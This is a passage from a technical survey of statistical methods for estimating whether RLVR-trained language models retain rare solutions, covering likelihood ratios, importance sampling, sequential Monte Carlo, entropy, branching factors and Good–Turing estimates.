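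KL improved throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model lowered its average loss by favouring the common rule over the rare one. At small N, KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well across checkpoints, but at large N coverage predicted it better.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model always follows one of the two rules but can't tell which kind of graph it has:

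| Probability of following the common rule | KL | Cov_5 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 94.1% |

The second model has the lower KL and a much better chance of succeeding in one attempt. With five attempts it does worse than the first, because it still fails on 59% of the graphs that need the rare rule.

However, some of the agreement between coverage and pass@N is built into the task. The expert always gives the same path for a given graph, so its probability for that path is 1, and the ratio is 1 divided by the tested model's probability. Pass@N depends on the same probability. The agreement might be weaker on mathematics problems with many correct solutions. This problem doesn't affect the finding that KL can improve while pass@N gets worse.

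In a second experiment, they trained models on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. On 5% of the graphs, half the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the expert's rule for choosing was too hard to learn. Final KL grew in proportion to the number of layers, while final coverage did not change. If a model simply guessed at each choice, its log ratios on the hard graphs would be 2.8, 5.5 and 8.3 for the three lengths, but Cov_10 would be 5% in every case. With a larger N, coverage would depend somewhat on length. At N = 1,000, guessing would cover the hard graphs with 8 or 16 layers but not those with 24.

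### Where the expert's probabilities come from

Coverage usually can't be computed because it depends on the expert's probability for each trace, and a person who writes a solution doesn't supply that probability. The tester can compute the tested model's average loss on human-written solutions, but that loss includes the unpredictability of the human wording as well as the KL.

When the expert is a language model, the tester can score its traces under both models. Chen, Huang and colleagues make this exception for teacher models, and it also applies to an RLVR model compared with its base. The tester samples traces from the RLVR model, subtracts the base model's log-probability from the RLVR model's for each trace, and counts how many differences are at least log N. If 10 of 200 traces reach this threshold, the estimated fraction is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Measuring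 coverage at N = 1 billion attempts takes no more computing than at N = 10.

To study success, the tester should leave out the expert's wrong traces. The expert is then the RLVR model restricted to correct traces, so each correct trace becomes more probable. If the RLVR model solves the problem 80% of the time, the tester divides the probability of each correct trace by 0.8, which adds 0.22 to every log ratio.

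A tester who doesn't have an expert's probabilities can still compare several candidate models on the same supplied solutions. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament that computes, for every pair of candidates, how often one gives a solution at least N times the probability that the other does. It picks the candidate whose worst result against any other candidate is best. In the graph puzzle, the tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing the lowest KL did. But it only ranks the candidates, so if all of them give the solutions equally tiny probabilities, the ratios will be close to 1 and no candidate will appear to lack coverage.

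### Estimating the base model's success from RLVR samples

Likelihood ratios can also give an estimate of the base model's success probability, even when it is too small to measure by sampling the base model. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. The base model's success probability is:

s_base(x) = Σ P_base(y | x) × c(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by the RLVR model's probability gives:

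s_base(x) = Σ P_RL(y | x) × c(y) × [P_base(y | x) / P_RL(y | x)]

A tester can estimate the base model's probability of success by sampling traces from the RLVR model, giving each correct trace a weight of P_base/P_RL and each wrong one a weight of zero, and averaging the weights. This method, called importance sampling, requires the RLVR model to give nonzero probability to every correct trace that the base model can write.

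Suppose the RLVR model succeeds 80% of the time, and every correct trace has a log ratio of 7, which gives it a weight of e^−7, or 0.00091. The base model's success probability is 0.8 × 0.00091 = 0.00073, or about 1 in 1,370. With 100 RLVR samples, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 5%. Getting the same precision by counting the base model's successes would take roughly 550,000 attempts.

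We would see these equal log ratios if RLVR followed the idealised formula from the previous section, with e^7 as the common factor for correct traces. A wide spread of log ratios among correct traces therefore shows that training also favoured some correct traces over others.

The best possible sampler would write only correct traces, in the same relative proportions as the base model does. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the weights would then have no variance. Every trace would have a weight of exactly s_base(x), so one sample would be enough to find s_base(x).

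### When a few traces carry most of the weight

In practice, log ratios vary between traces, so a few traces can dominate the average. Suppose 99% of an RLVR model's correct traces have a log ratio of 20 and 1% have a log ratio of 5. The rare traces account for nearly all of the base model's success probability, because each has about 3.3 million times the weight of a common one. A sample of 50 correct traces has a 61% chance of containing no rare traces, and the estimate would then be about 33,000 times too low.

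A common warning sign is a low effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is close to 1 if one trace has almost all the weight. But it can be high even if the sample contains none of the important traces. In the example, all 50 weights would be equal, so the effective sample size would be 50, the maximum.

Long traces make this worse because differences between the models accumulate over thousands of tokens. If the log ratios of correct traces follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, it takes about 800,000 correct traces to reduce the standard error to 10%. With a standard deviation of 10, the average weight is e^50 times the median weight, and no feasible sample is large enough.

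Importance sampling gives the right value on average, and its weights are never negative, so the estimate has at most a 10% chance of being ten or more times too high. There is no similar limit on how often it is too low. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the base model can solve the problem, while a low estimate may only mean that the sample missed the important traces.

RLVR can cause this by making some kinds of solution much rarer. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen models gradually stopped writing Python solutions. Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time in code and 0.07% of the time in prose, and the RLVR model almost never writes code. The RLVR samples will contain only prose, and the estimate will be about 0.07%, which is 30 times too low.

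A mixed sample guards against this. The tester draws half the traces from each model and treats them all as samples from the average of the two distributions. The weight of a correct trace is then:

P_base(y | x) / [½ × P_base(y | x) + ½ × P_RL(y | x)]

This ratio cannot exceed 2, so no single trace can dominate a large sample. If the mixed sample has 400 traces, the 200 from the base model should include about four correct solutions in code. The mixture doesn't help with a kind of solution that both models write too rarely to sample.

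The probabilities must also match the settings that produced the traces. If the tester samples from the RLVR model at temperature 0.6 but computes P_RL at temperature 1, the weights are wrong. Even an average error of 0.01 nats per token changes the weight of a 1,000-token trace by a factor of about 22,000. The settings for P_base determine which success probability the result estimates, so they should match the settings used for the base-model attempts the tester wants to explain. If top-p sampling removes a token from the RLVR model's options, its samples can't include any base-model solution that needs that token.

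### Rare outputs with a known answer

Testing such methods requires cases where the true probability is known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with very small transformers of one, two or four layers. They asked how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice for the next token. The model always takes its most probable token, so the randomness comes from the input, whereas s(x) concerns repeated attempts at one fixed problem. They also had a different purpose, which was to estimate how often a model would do something undesirable on inputs too rare to turn up in testing.

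The experiments used eight kinds of random input, including English words, Spanish text and Python code, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs gave the true probabilities. Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the input distribution to favour words that raise the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find words that affect the score only in combination.

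Another method can estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the target. It takes the model's internal activations on the sampled inputs, just before they become token scores, and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Assuming the parts are independent, it combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other. The 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target. A simpler baseline fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

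For a true probability p and an estimate q, the error measure was p/q − log(p/q) − 1. It is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
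| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and the random walk was clearly ahead on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between words matter more in larger models. But the results varied considerably by input. On Spanish text, the four-layer model's error was 1.66 with separate positions and 2.19 with the random walk, the reverse of the overall order.

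Even the best methods were imprecise. A method whose estimates were all 3.8 times too low would have an error of about 1.48. The researchers also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the known probabilities of the other targets, which a tester could not do for a skill whose probability is unknown.

Recombining activations did worse because the two parts are not really independent. It improved with many more samples, but levelled off short of the importance samplers. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for examples. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often this happens by treating the output as random. In principle, such an estimate could show, without anyone seeing a solution, that a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance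 of solving a problem. However, the experiments covered single tokens, and a mathematical solution depends on thousands.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest targets, so it estimates their probability as zero. Methods that assume independent activations tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. The paper's method instead splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If reaching a high score requires passing six levels, and each has a 10% chance given the one before, the total probability is one in a million. A few hundred samples per level can be enough to estimate each of these chances. The method needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, which a checker that marks only final answers doesn't provide.

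### Keeping the promising partial solutions

Sequential Monte Carlo applies a similar idea to a solution as the model writes it. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, a program extends many partial traces in parallel and periodically replaces some of the unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. A separate "twist function" scores how promising each partial trace is. The ideal twist function would give the base model's exact chance of reaching a correct answer from that partial trace.

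Suppose a model has a 1% chance of choosing the right method for a problem, and a 1% chance of carrying it out correctly once chosen. Its success probability is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary attempts have about a 10% chance of including a success. With sequential Monte Carlo, about 10 of 1,000 partial traces use the right method. If the twist function identifies them, the program replaces the other 990 with copies of these. About 10 of the resulting 1,000 traces then succeed. The estimate is the product of the two success rates, 1% and 1%, so the copying doesn't inflate it.

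The estimate is correct on average even if the twist function is poor, because the final weights correct for its mistakes. But a poor function makes the estimate more variable and can discard the few traces that would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues train the function to recognise promising partial traces, partly using examples that meet the final requirement, which are scarce when the base model almost never succeeds. Correct RLVR traces could supply approximate examples, but the function might then learn to recognise only the kinds of solution that RLVR favours.

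They applied the method to undesirable outputs, reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text. The first half of a review often shows how it will end, but judging whether an unfinished argument will solve a hard mathematics problem may be nearly as hard as finishing it.

### Limits from both sides

Zhao and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on the log of the quantity that their method estimates. If the requirement is a correct answer, this quantity is s(x). The simplest versions use only likelihood ratios, with no copying of partial traces. From the RLVR model's correct traces we get:

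s_base(x) ≥ s_RL(x) × exp(−average log ratio)

This follows from the rule that an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average. The bound is cautious, but it is easier to estimate than the average weight, because averaging log ratios prevents one trace from contributing millions of times as much as another. From the base model's correct traces we get an upper bound:

s_base(x) ≤ s_RL(x) × exp(average of log P_base(y | x) − log P_RL(y | x))

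Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, with half of its correct solutions in code and half in prose. After RLVR it succeeds 79% of the time in prose and 1% in code, and the relative probabilities of solutions within each kind stay the same. The lower bound is then 0.53% and the upper bound 4.5%. If training had made code even rarer, the upper bound would be higher. A wide gap is therefore a sign that one model's correct traces don't represent the other's. Using more samples at once, or sequential Monte Carlo with good twist functions, can narrow the gap.

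The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the base model's distribution of correct traces, so a correct trace from a person or from the RLVR model doesn't qualify. When every attempt by the base model has failed, the tester has no such sample and can use only the lower bound. The method therefore can't prove that a skill is absent in the cases that matter most in the dispute over RLVR.

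The likelihood-ratio bound is more useful for the 175 questions that Wu and colleagues' base model solved and the trained model did not. The tester can swap the models' roles and score the base model's correct traces under the trained model. Suppose the base model solves one of these questions 2% of the time, and the log-probability of its correct traces is on average 6 nats lower under the trained model than under the base model. The trained model's success probability is then at least 0.02 × e^−6, or about 1 in 20,000. If the true value is close to this bound, there is a 90% chance that 2,048 attempts will contain no success, even though the trained model can still solve the question very rarely.

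For the 48 questions that only the trained model solved, the tester can score that model's correct traces under the base model. Suppose the trained model succeeds half the time and training raised the probability of all correct traces equally. A log ratio of 8.5 between the trained and base models' probabilities would then mean that the base model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a log ratio of 91 would put the chance near 1 in 10^40. The tester can easily distinguish these cases by scoring traces, but not by sampling. The smaller ratio would be strong evidence that the base model could already produce a solution. If the ratio were 91, the base model might still be able to produce one in another way. Wu and colleagues' perplexity comparison doesn't supply these ratios, because it used traces from outside models.

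### Whether reinforcement learning needs coverage

RLVR can reward a correct trace only after the model has written one, so it seems that a base model with very poor coverage should be hard to train. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a version of this claim for methods that improve a base model by sampling responses and asking for their rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base. Let Y be the number of possible responses, β the strength of the penalty and d the number of parameters. C* is a limit on the coverage coefficient, which summarises how much more probable the best penalised model makes its responses than the base model does.

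The theorem says that any method that works for every problem of a certain type must, on some of them, pay one of two costs. Either it asks for at least Y/8 rewards, or it requests a number of samples at least of this order:

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*}

The first requirement is usually impossible to meet, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. When the penalty is weak and the model has enough parameters, the first two terms of the second requirement are large, and the requirement then grows in line with C*, however well the method explores. If the best model makes its responses ten billion times as probable as the base model does, training may need on the order of ten billion samples.

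This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that RLVR on mathematics must be this inefficient. The proof uses a single prompt, so the model has no easier problems to practise on. Real training uses thousands of prompts, and what a model learns on one can raise its chances on another. Chen, Huang and colleagues also say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear, although they cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage.

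Suppose a base model has a 1 in 100 million chance of solving a hard problem, and three rounds of training on easier problems each make it 100 times as likely to succeed. Its chance is then 1 in 100, and RLVR can start to reward its solutions to the hard problem directly. Training reaches this point without sampling 100 million attempts at the hard problem, even though the base model's coverage of the solutions was very poor.

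## Entropy, effective number of outputs and unseen answers

Testing a model with log-probabilities, rankings or likelihood ratios requires a correct solution to score. Without one, a tester can still measure how varied the model's outputs are and estimate the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. Neither figure shows whether any of the answers is correct.

### Entropy of tokens, traces and answers

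Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and ln K if K outcomes are equally likely. A tester can compute it for the next token, the whole trace or the final answer.

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. One pass of the model over a sampled trace gives the entropy at every position, and the tester averages these values.

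Trace entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over whole texts. By the chain rule, it is the sum over all positions of the average token entropy. A tester can estimate it by sampling traces and averaging either their summed token entropies or their negative log-probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found in *LLM Probability Concentration* that the two agree closely per token once a text is more than a few dozen tokens long.

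To estimate answer entropy, the tester samples many traces, extracts their final answers and applies the entropy formula to the observed frequencies. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Entropy can differ greatly between these levels. A 1,000-token solution with an average token entropy of 0.44 nats has a trace entropy of 440 nats. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so its answer entropy can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the solution is to an AIME problem, at least 433 of the 440 nats therefore come from variation among solutions that reach the same answer.

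### The effective number of outputs

The exponential of the entropy of a model's outputs is the effective number of outputs, the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and ten other answers 1% of the time each. Its answer entropy is 0.56 nats, so it has about 1.7 effective answers, although it gives eleven different ones.

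Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, use a family of measures called Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q is:

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much rare outputs matter. At q = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the exponential of the entropy.

| Order | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of different answers, however rare | 11 |
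| 1 | The exponential of the entropy | 1.74 |
| 2 | One divided by the chance that two samples agree | 1.23 |

Order 0 is the most relevant to latent skill because it counts even answers that the model almost never gives. It is also the hardest to estimate because the rarest answers are missing from a sample.

None of these numbers depends on which answers are correct. If one of the ten rare answers is right, 100 samples will include it 63% of the time. If all eleven answers are wrong, sampling them will never solve the problem. The effective number of answers is 1.7 in both cases.

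Entropy can also rise or fall as a model improves. Wu and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, where the right one starts with a probability of 10%. Training that multiplies its odds by nine raises this to 50%, and the effective number of answers rises from 1.38 to 2. Multiplying the odds by nine again raises the probability to 90%, and the effective number falls back to 1.38. So a model that is usually right can have the same entropy as one that is usually wrong.

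Very rare answers hardly affect entropy. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes about 0.0009 nats, so a model could lose it without a detectable change in entropy, even though a few tens of thousands of attempts would probably have produced it before the loss.

Small samples also make entropy look too low, because they miss rare answers. With 32 samples from the eleven-answer example, the average estimate is 0.42 nats instead of the true 0.56. A sample of 32 also can't show more than 32 effective answers, however varied the model's outputs are.

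### Token and answer entropy after RLVR

Wu and colleagues measured both entropies before and after RLVR. They drew 32 responses per problem at their usual sampling settings and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. AceReason and Skywork are other RLVR-trained models, and their 7-billion-parameter versions share a base model.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
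|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.16 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.54 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.14 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark. The effective number of answers per problem fell from about 3.7 to 1.9 for ProRL and from 5.0 to 1.8 for DAPO-32B. The true drops are probably larger, because small samples underestimate entropy more when a model's answers are more varied.

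Token entropy, by contrast, rose in two models and fell in the other three. On all five benchmarks, Skywork had lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than AceReason-7B. A model can have high token entropy at every step and still reach the same answer each time, because many different wordings can lead to that answer. Its answers can also vary when token entropy is low.

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging per token. Skywork's responses averaged 10,096 tokens and AceReason-7B's averaged 6,995. Multiplying average token entropy by average length gives a trace entropy of roughly 1,600 nats for both, which largely removes the difference between them. By the same rough calculation, ProRL's trace entropy fell from about 4,600 nats to 3,400 because its responses became much shorter, while DAPO-32B's rose from about 260 to 1,450. Claims that RLVR made a model's reasoning more or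 less varied therefore need to specify the type of entropy.

Wu and colleagues counted all unfinished responses as one answer, "NA", which makes the answer entropies harder to interpret. Under this rule, a model that gives the right answer 70% of the time and reaches the length limit the rest of the time has 1.8 effective answers, although it has given only one. If training makes it finish within the limit, its answer entropy falls to zero even though it has lost no answers. Unfinished responses may have affected the base models more than the trained ones in some comparisons. On AIME 2024, ProRL's base model averaged more than 16,000 tokens, half the permitted length, while ProRL averaged fewer than 8,000.

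### Whether falling entropy limits what training can achieve

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models with three reinforcement learning methods and no penalty for moving away from the base. Token entropy collapsed early. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, it fell by 73%, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted this relationship between the entropy H and the test score R:

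R = −a × e^H + b

Since e^H is the effective number of next tokens, the score rises linearly as that number falls. If a is 20 points and b is 65, a model with two effective tokens per step scores 25. With one effective token it scores 45, which is the maximum because the number can't go below one. Curves fitted to the first 36 updates predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

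They explain the fall by how training reinforces tokens. *ENVS* (2026) restates their formula for the change in entropy after a small update:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log P, A)

Here η is the step size, and A, the advantage, is how much better than average a choice turned out. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if likely choices tend to be the better ones. Entropy falls when training reinforces choices that were already likely. In the two-answer example, the covariance is about −0.20 when the right answer has a 10% chance, so entropy rises, and +0.20 when it has a 90% chance, so entropy falls. The formula allows entropy to rise whenever rare choices turn out best, so *ENVS* goes too far in claiming that this kind of training can't raise entropy without an explicit bonus for it. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive in practice.

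*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the same entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. It links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes the same self-reinforcing narrowing that Nguyen and colleagues reproduced in simulation.

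It is less clear that the ceiling is real. Entropy and score both change during training, so a close fit doesn't show that one limits the other. Cui and colleagues' own remedies also produce scores that don't fit the curve. One of them, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page they wrote for a training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which it settled in ordinary training. The formula predicts a lower score at higher entropy, but the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The curve therefore describes training without such measures, and doesn't limit what the model can learn.

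Higher entropy does not reliably help either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by reducing entropy. Reducing entropy can backfire because repetitive text also has low entropy, and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model collapsed when low entropy was its only reward.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that their rankings did not follow entropy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500 with greedy decoding. Clip-Cov, the other remedy from Cui and colleagues, had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates, as its responses reached the length limit without giving an answer.

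The results with many attempts matter more for latent skill. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, DAPO had the highest greedy accuracy on MATH-500, at 77.2%. Within 64 attempts, however, it solved 92.6% of the problems, compared with 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for a method called EP-GRPO. Those gaps are 7 and 11 problems out of 500, so they are weak evidence that entropy-preserving methods retain more rare solutions.

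### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues use the exponential of the entropy per token, which they call the branching factor, to study other kinds of post-training, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. If a model has B effective choices at each of N steps, it has B^N effective texts, so small differences in B compound. They measured branching factors of 1.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.23 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Over 1,000 tokens, the first would have about 10^40 times as many effective texts as the second.

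Instruction-tuned models usually had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. In one series of checkpoints tested on story writing, fine-tuning on example responses lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training on human preferences lowered it to 2.17.

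To find out why, they let a base model with 70 billion parameters write the response, but inserted a word from a much smaller instruction-tuned model wherever the base model was unsure. Most insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. They conclude that the base model already contained narrow, predictable ways of continuing, and that instruction tuning mainly steers it toward them. This is a claim about eliciting a style of response, since the branching factor would fall just as much if the predictable continuation led to a wrong answer.

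The branching factor also usually falls as a response gets longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model is closing in on a solution. In both base and tuned models, replacing the start of the model's own text with random tokens raised the branching factor sharply, and then it fell again.

An average branching factor also doesn't show where in a text the model has choices. Yang and colleagues compare two models that each produce four equally likely two-token texts. One chooses between two tokens at each step, while the other chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. Similarly, a model that chooses among several methods and then writes a fixed solution could have the same branching factor as one that always uses the same method in varied wording. The branching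 factor also depends on the tokeniser and the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used top-p 0.9, so their branching factors leave out the unlikely tokens that a rare solution may need.

### Answers that have not appeared

Suppose 32 samples contain nine different answers. One appears 22 times, two appear twice each, and six appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of the answers that have not appeared, is the number of answers seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of samples, n:

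missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 6/32, or about 19%

This is because any of the 32 samples could equally well have been drawn last. The last sample would have been a new answer only if no other sample matched it, which is true of six of the 32. The share of such samples therefore estimates the chance that another sample will be new. In the earlier eleven-answer example, 100 samples would contain an average of 3.7 answers seen once, which gives an average estimate of 3.7%. The true missing mass also averages 3.7%.

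One batch of 32 samples is too small to estimate the missing mass precisely. Another batch could easily contain three answers seen once, or ten, and the estimate would be 9% or 31%. The estimate can also be zero when the model has answers that the batch missed. If a model gives its most likely answer 95% of the time, there is a 19% chance that all 32 samples are that answer, and the estimated entropy and missing mass would then both be zero.

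Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number of different answers, using f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

number of answers ≥ number seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For the 32 samples, this is 9 + 36/4 = 18. The bound applies on average, so chance can push a single estimate above the true number. The bound is accurate when the rare answers are about equally likely, as in the eleven-answer example, but can otherwise be far too low. Suppose the favourite answer falls to 80%, and another 1,000 answers get 0.01% each. After 100 samples, about 994 answers remain unseen on average, but the formula applied to the average counts gives 49. Good–Turing still gives the right missing mass, about 13.6%. Samples are much better for estimating the total probability of unseen answers than for estimating how many there are.

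### Whether the correct answer is among them

If none of the 32 samples is correct, the correct answer's probability can't exceed the missing mass, which is estimated at 19%. The 32 failures alone give a tighter limit, with a 95% upper bound of about 9%. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all unseen answers, so it gives no more information about one particular answer than the run of failures does.

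The missing mass also doesn't show that the correct answer has a useful probability. On an AIME problem, the unseen 19% could be spread over hundreds of wrong numbers, while the correct answer has a probability of one in a billion. A model that misreads the problem may produce many new answers without getting any closer to the correct one.

The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue sampling. If the missing mass is 19%, about six of the next 32 samples should be new answers. If it is 0.1%, another 100 samples will probably contain none. Further sampling has a greater chance of producing a correct answer in the first case, including one that is only a lucky guess.

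### Paraphrases and distinct meanings

So far we have assumed that we can tell when two answers are the same. A model that writes "1/2" half the time and "0.5" otherwise appears to have two effective answers, and an idea can be written as a sentence in far more ways. Paraphrases also add answers that appear only once, which inflates the Good–Turing estimate.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges. This keeps differences in wording from affecting the entropy, but mistakes in the grouping do affect it. Grouping that is too loose may even merge a right answer with a wrong one.

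McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied how to estimate semantic entropy from only ten samples. The usual method uses the observed frequencies and underestimates the entropy. One correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, first scales down every frequency to account for the estimated total probability of unseen answers. It then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the probability that an answer that frequent would appear in the sample. This gives rare answers more weight, to account for similar ones that did not appear.

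They also estimate the number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which is one minus the missing mass. This treats the share of probability covered as if it were the share of meanings found. In the eleven-answer example, 100 samples cover about 96% of the probability but find only 7.3 of the 11 answers on average, so the method estimates 7.6. For the sample of 32, the various estimates are:

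| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Different answers seen | 9 |
| Number of answers, from Good–Turing coverage | 11.1 |
| Number of answers, from Chao's lower bound | 18 |
| Effective number, from observed frequencies | 3.5 |
| Effective number, from the Chao–Shen estimator | 5.5 |

McCabe and colleagues' method uses the larger of two counts, the Good–Turing count and one based on how strongly the answers imply each other. They tested it with five models on four sets of questions, treating an estimate from 100 samples as the true value. It had the smallest error in all 20 combinations. On biomedical questions with Mistral-7B, its mean squared error was 0.73, compared with 2.04 for the usual method.

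The estimated number of meanings was also among the best ways of detecting wrong answers without access to the model's probabilities. On average, then, a model that gives many different answers is more likely to be wrong. But this method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, and it doesn't show whether one of the other answers was right.

### How many theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) use similar estimators to measure knowledge that a model has but did not show. They asked nine models to list 20 theorems in each of 30,000 separate queries and 50 diseases in each of 3,000. They checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia and a database of diseases, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared.

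These counts can be used to predict how many new items would appear in t times as many further samples:

new items ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

For the sample of 32 answers above, another 32 should produce 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 new answers, where the −1 comes from the answer seen 22 times. For another 320 answers, that term alone is −10^22, so Li and colleagues use a smoothed version of the estimate, which reduces the weight of the higher terms and ignores items seen more than k times, with k set to 6, 8 or 10.

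They extrapolated to 100 times as many samples and treated the result as an estimate of everything the model knows. These are some of the counts for theorems:

| Model | Seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
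| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but had a higher estimated total, because more of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that the unseen part can change how models rank. They also say models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge. Their results for theorems and diseases don't fit that summary well, since 21 of the 36 shares are above 50%, and one is 100%.

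The totals themselves are doubtful. To test the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended to only one to three times as many samples, not 100. They also chose 100 because the estimates levelled off at about 80. With a fixed k, the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data. For k = 6, the estimate approaches:

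6f₁ − 15f₂ + 20f₃ − 15f₄ + 6f₅ − f₆

The levelling-off therefore doesn't show that the model has little left to reveal.

The estimates also apply to only one prompt. They were about 200 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 1,300 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Claude could probably state many more than 200 but kept listing the same famous ones. The method will probably miss any theorem that a model would almost never list but could state when asked directly. The totals therefore describe how varied a model's lists are and are a poor measure of how many theorems it can state.

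Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it. Counting methods of solution would be more useful for the dispute over RLVR. A tester could group a model's correct traces by method and use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next correct trace will use a method not yet seen. But a program would have to recognise when two traces use the same method. Li and colleagues consider this difficult for proofs, because they often combine several techniques, and leave it as an open problem.

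## Continuing from a supplied partial solution

A model that fails a problem thousands of times may still solve it when given the first few lines of a solution. To check this, a tester places the start of a correct solution in the model's context as if the model had written it. The model continues from this forced prefix, and the tester counts how often it reaches a correct answer. Repeating the test with longer prefixes of the same solution gives a curve of success rate against the share of the solution supplied.

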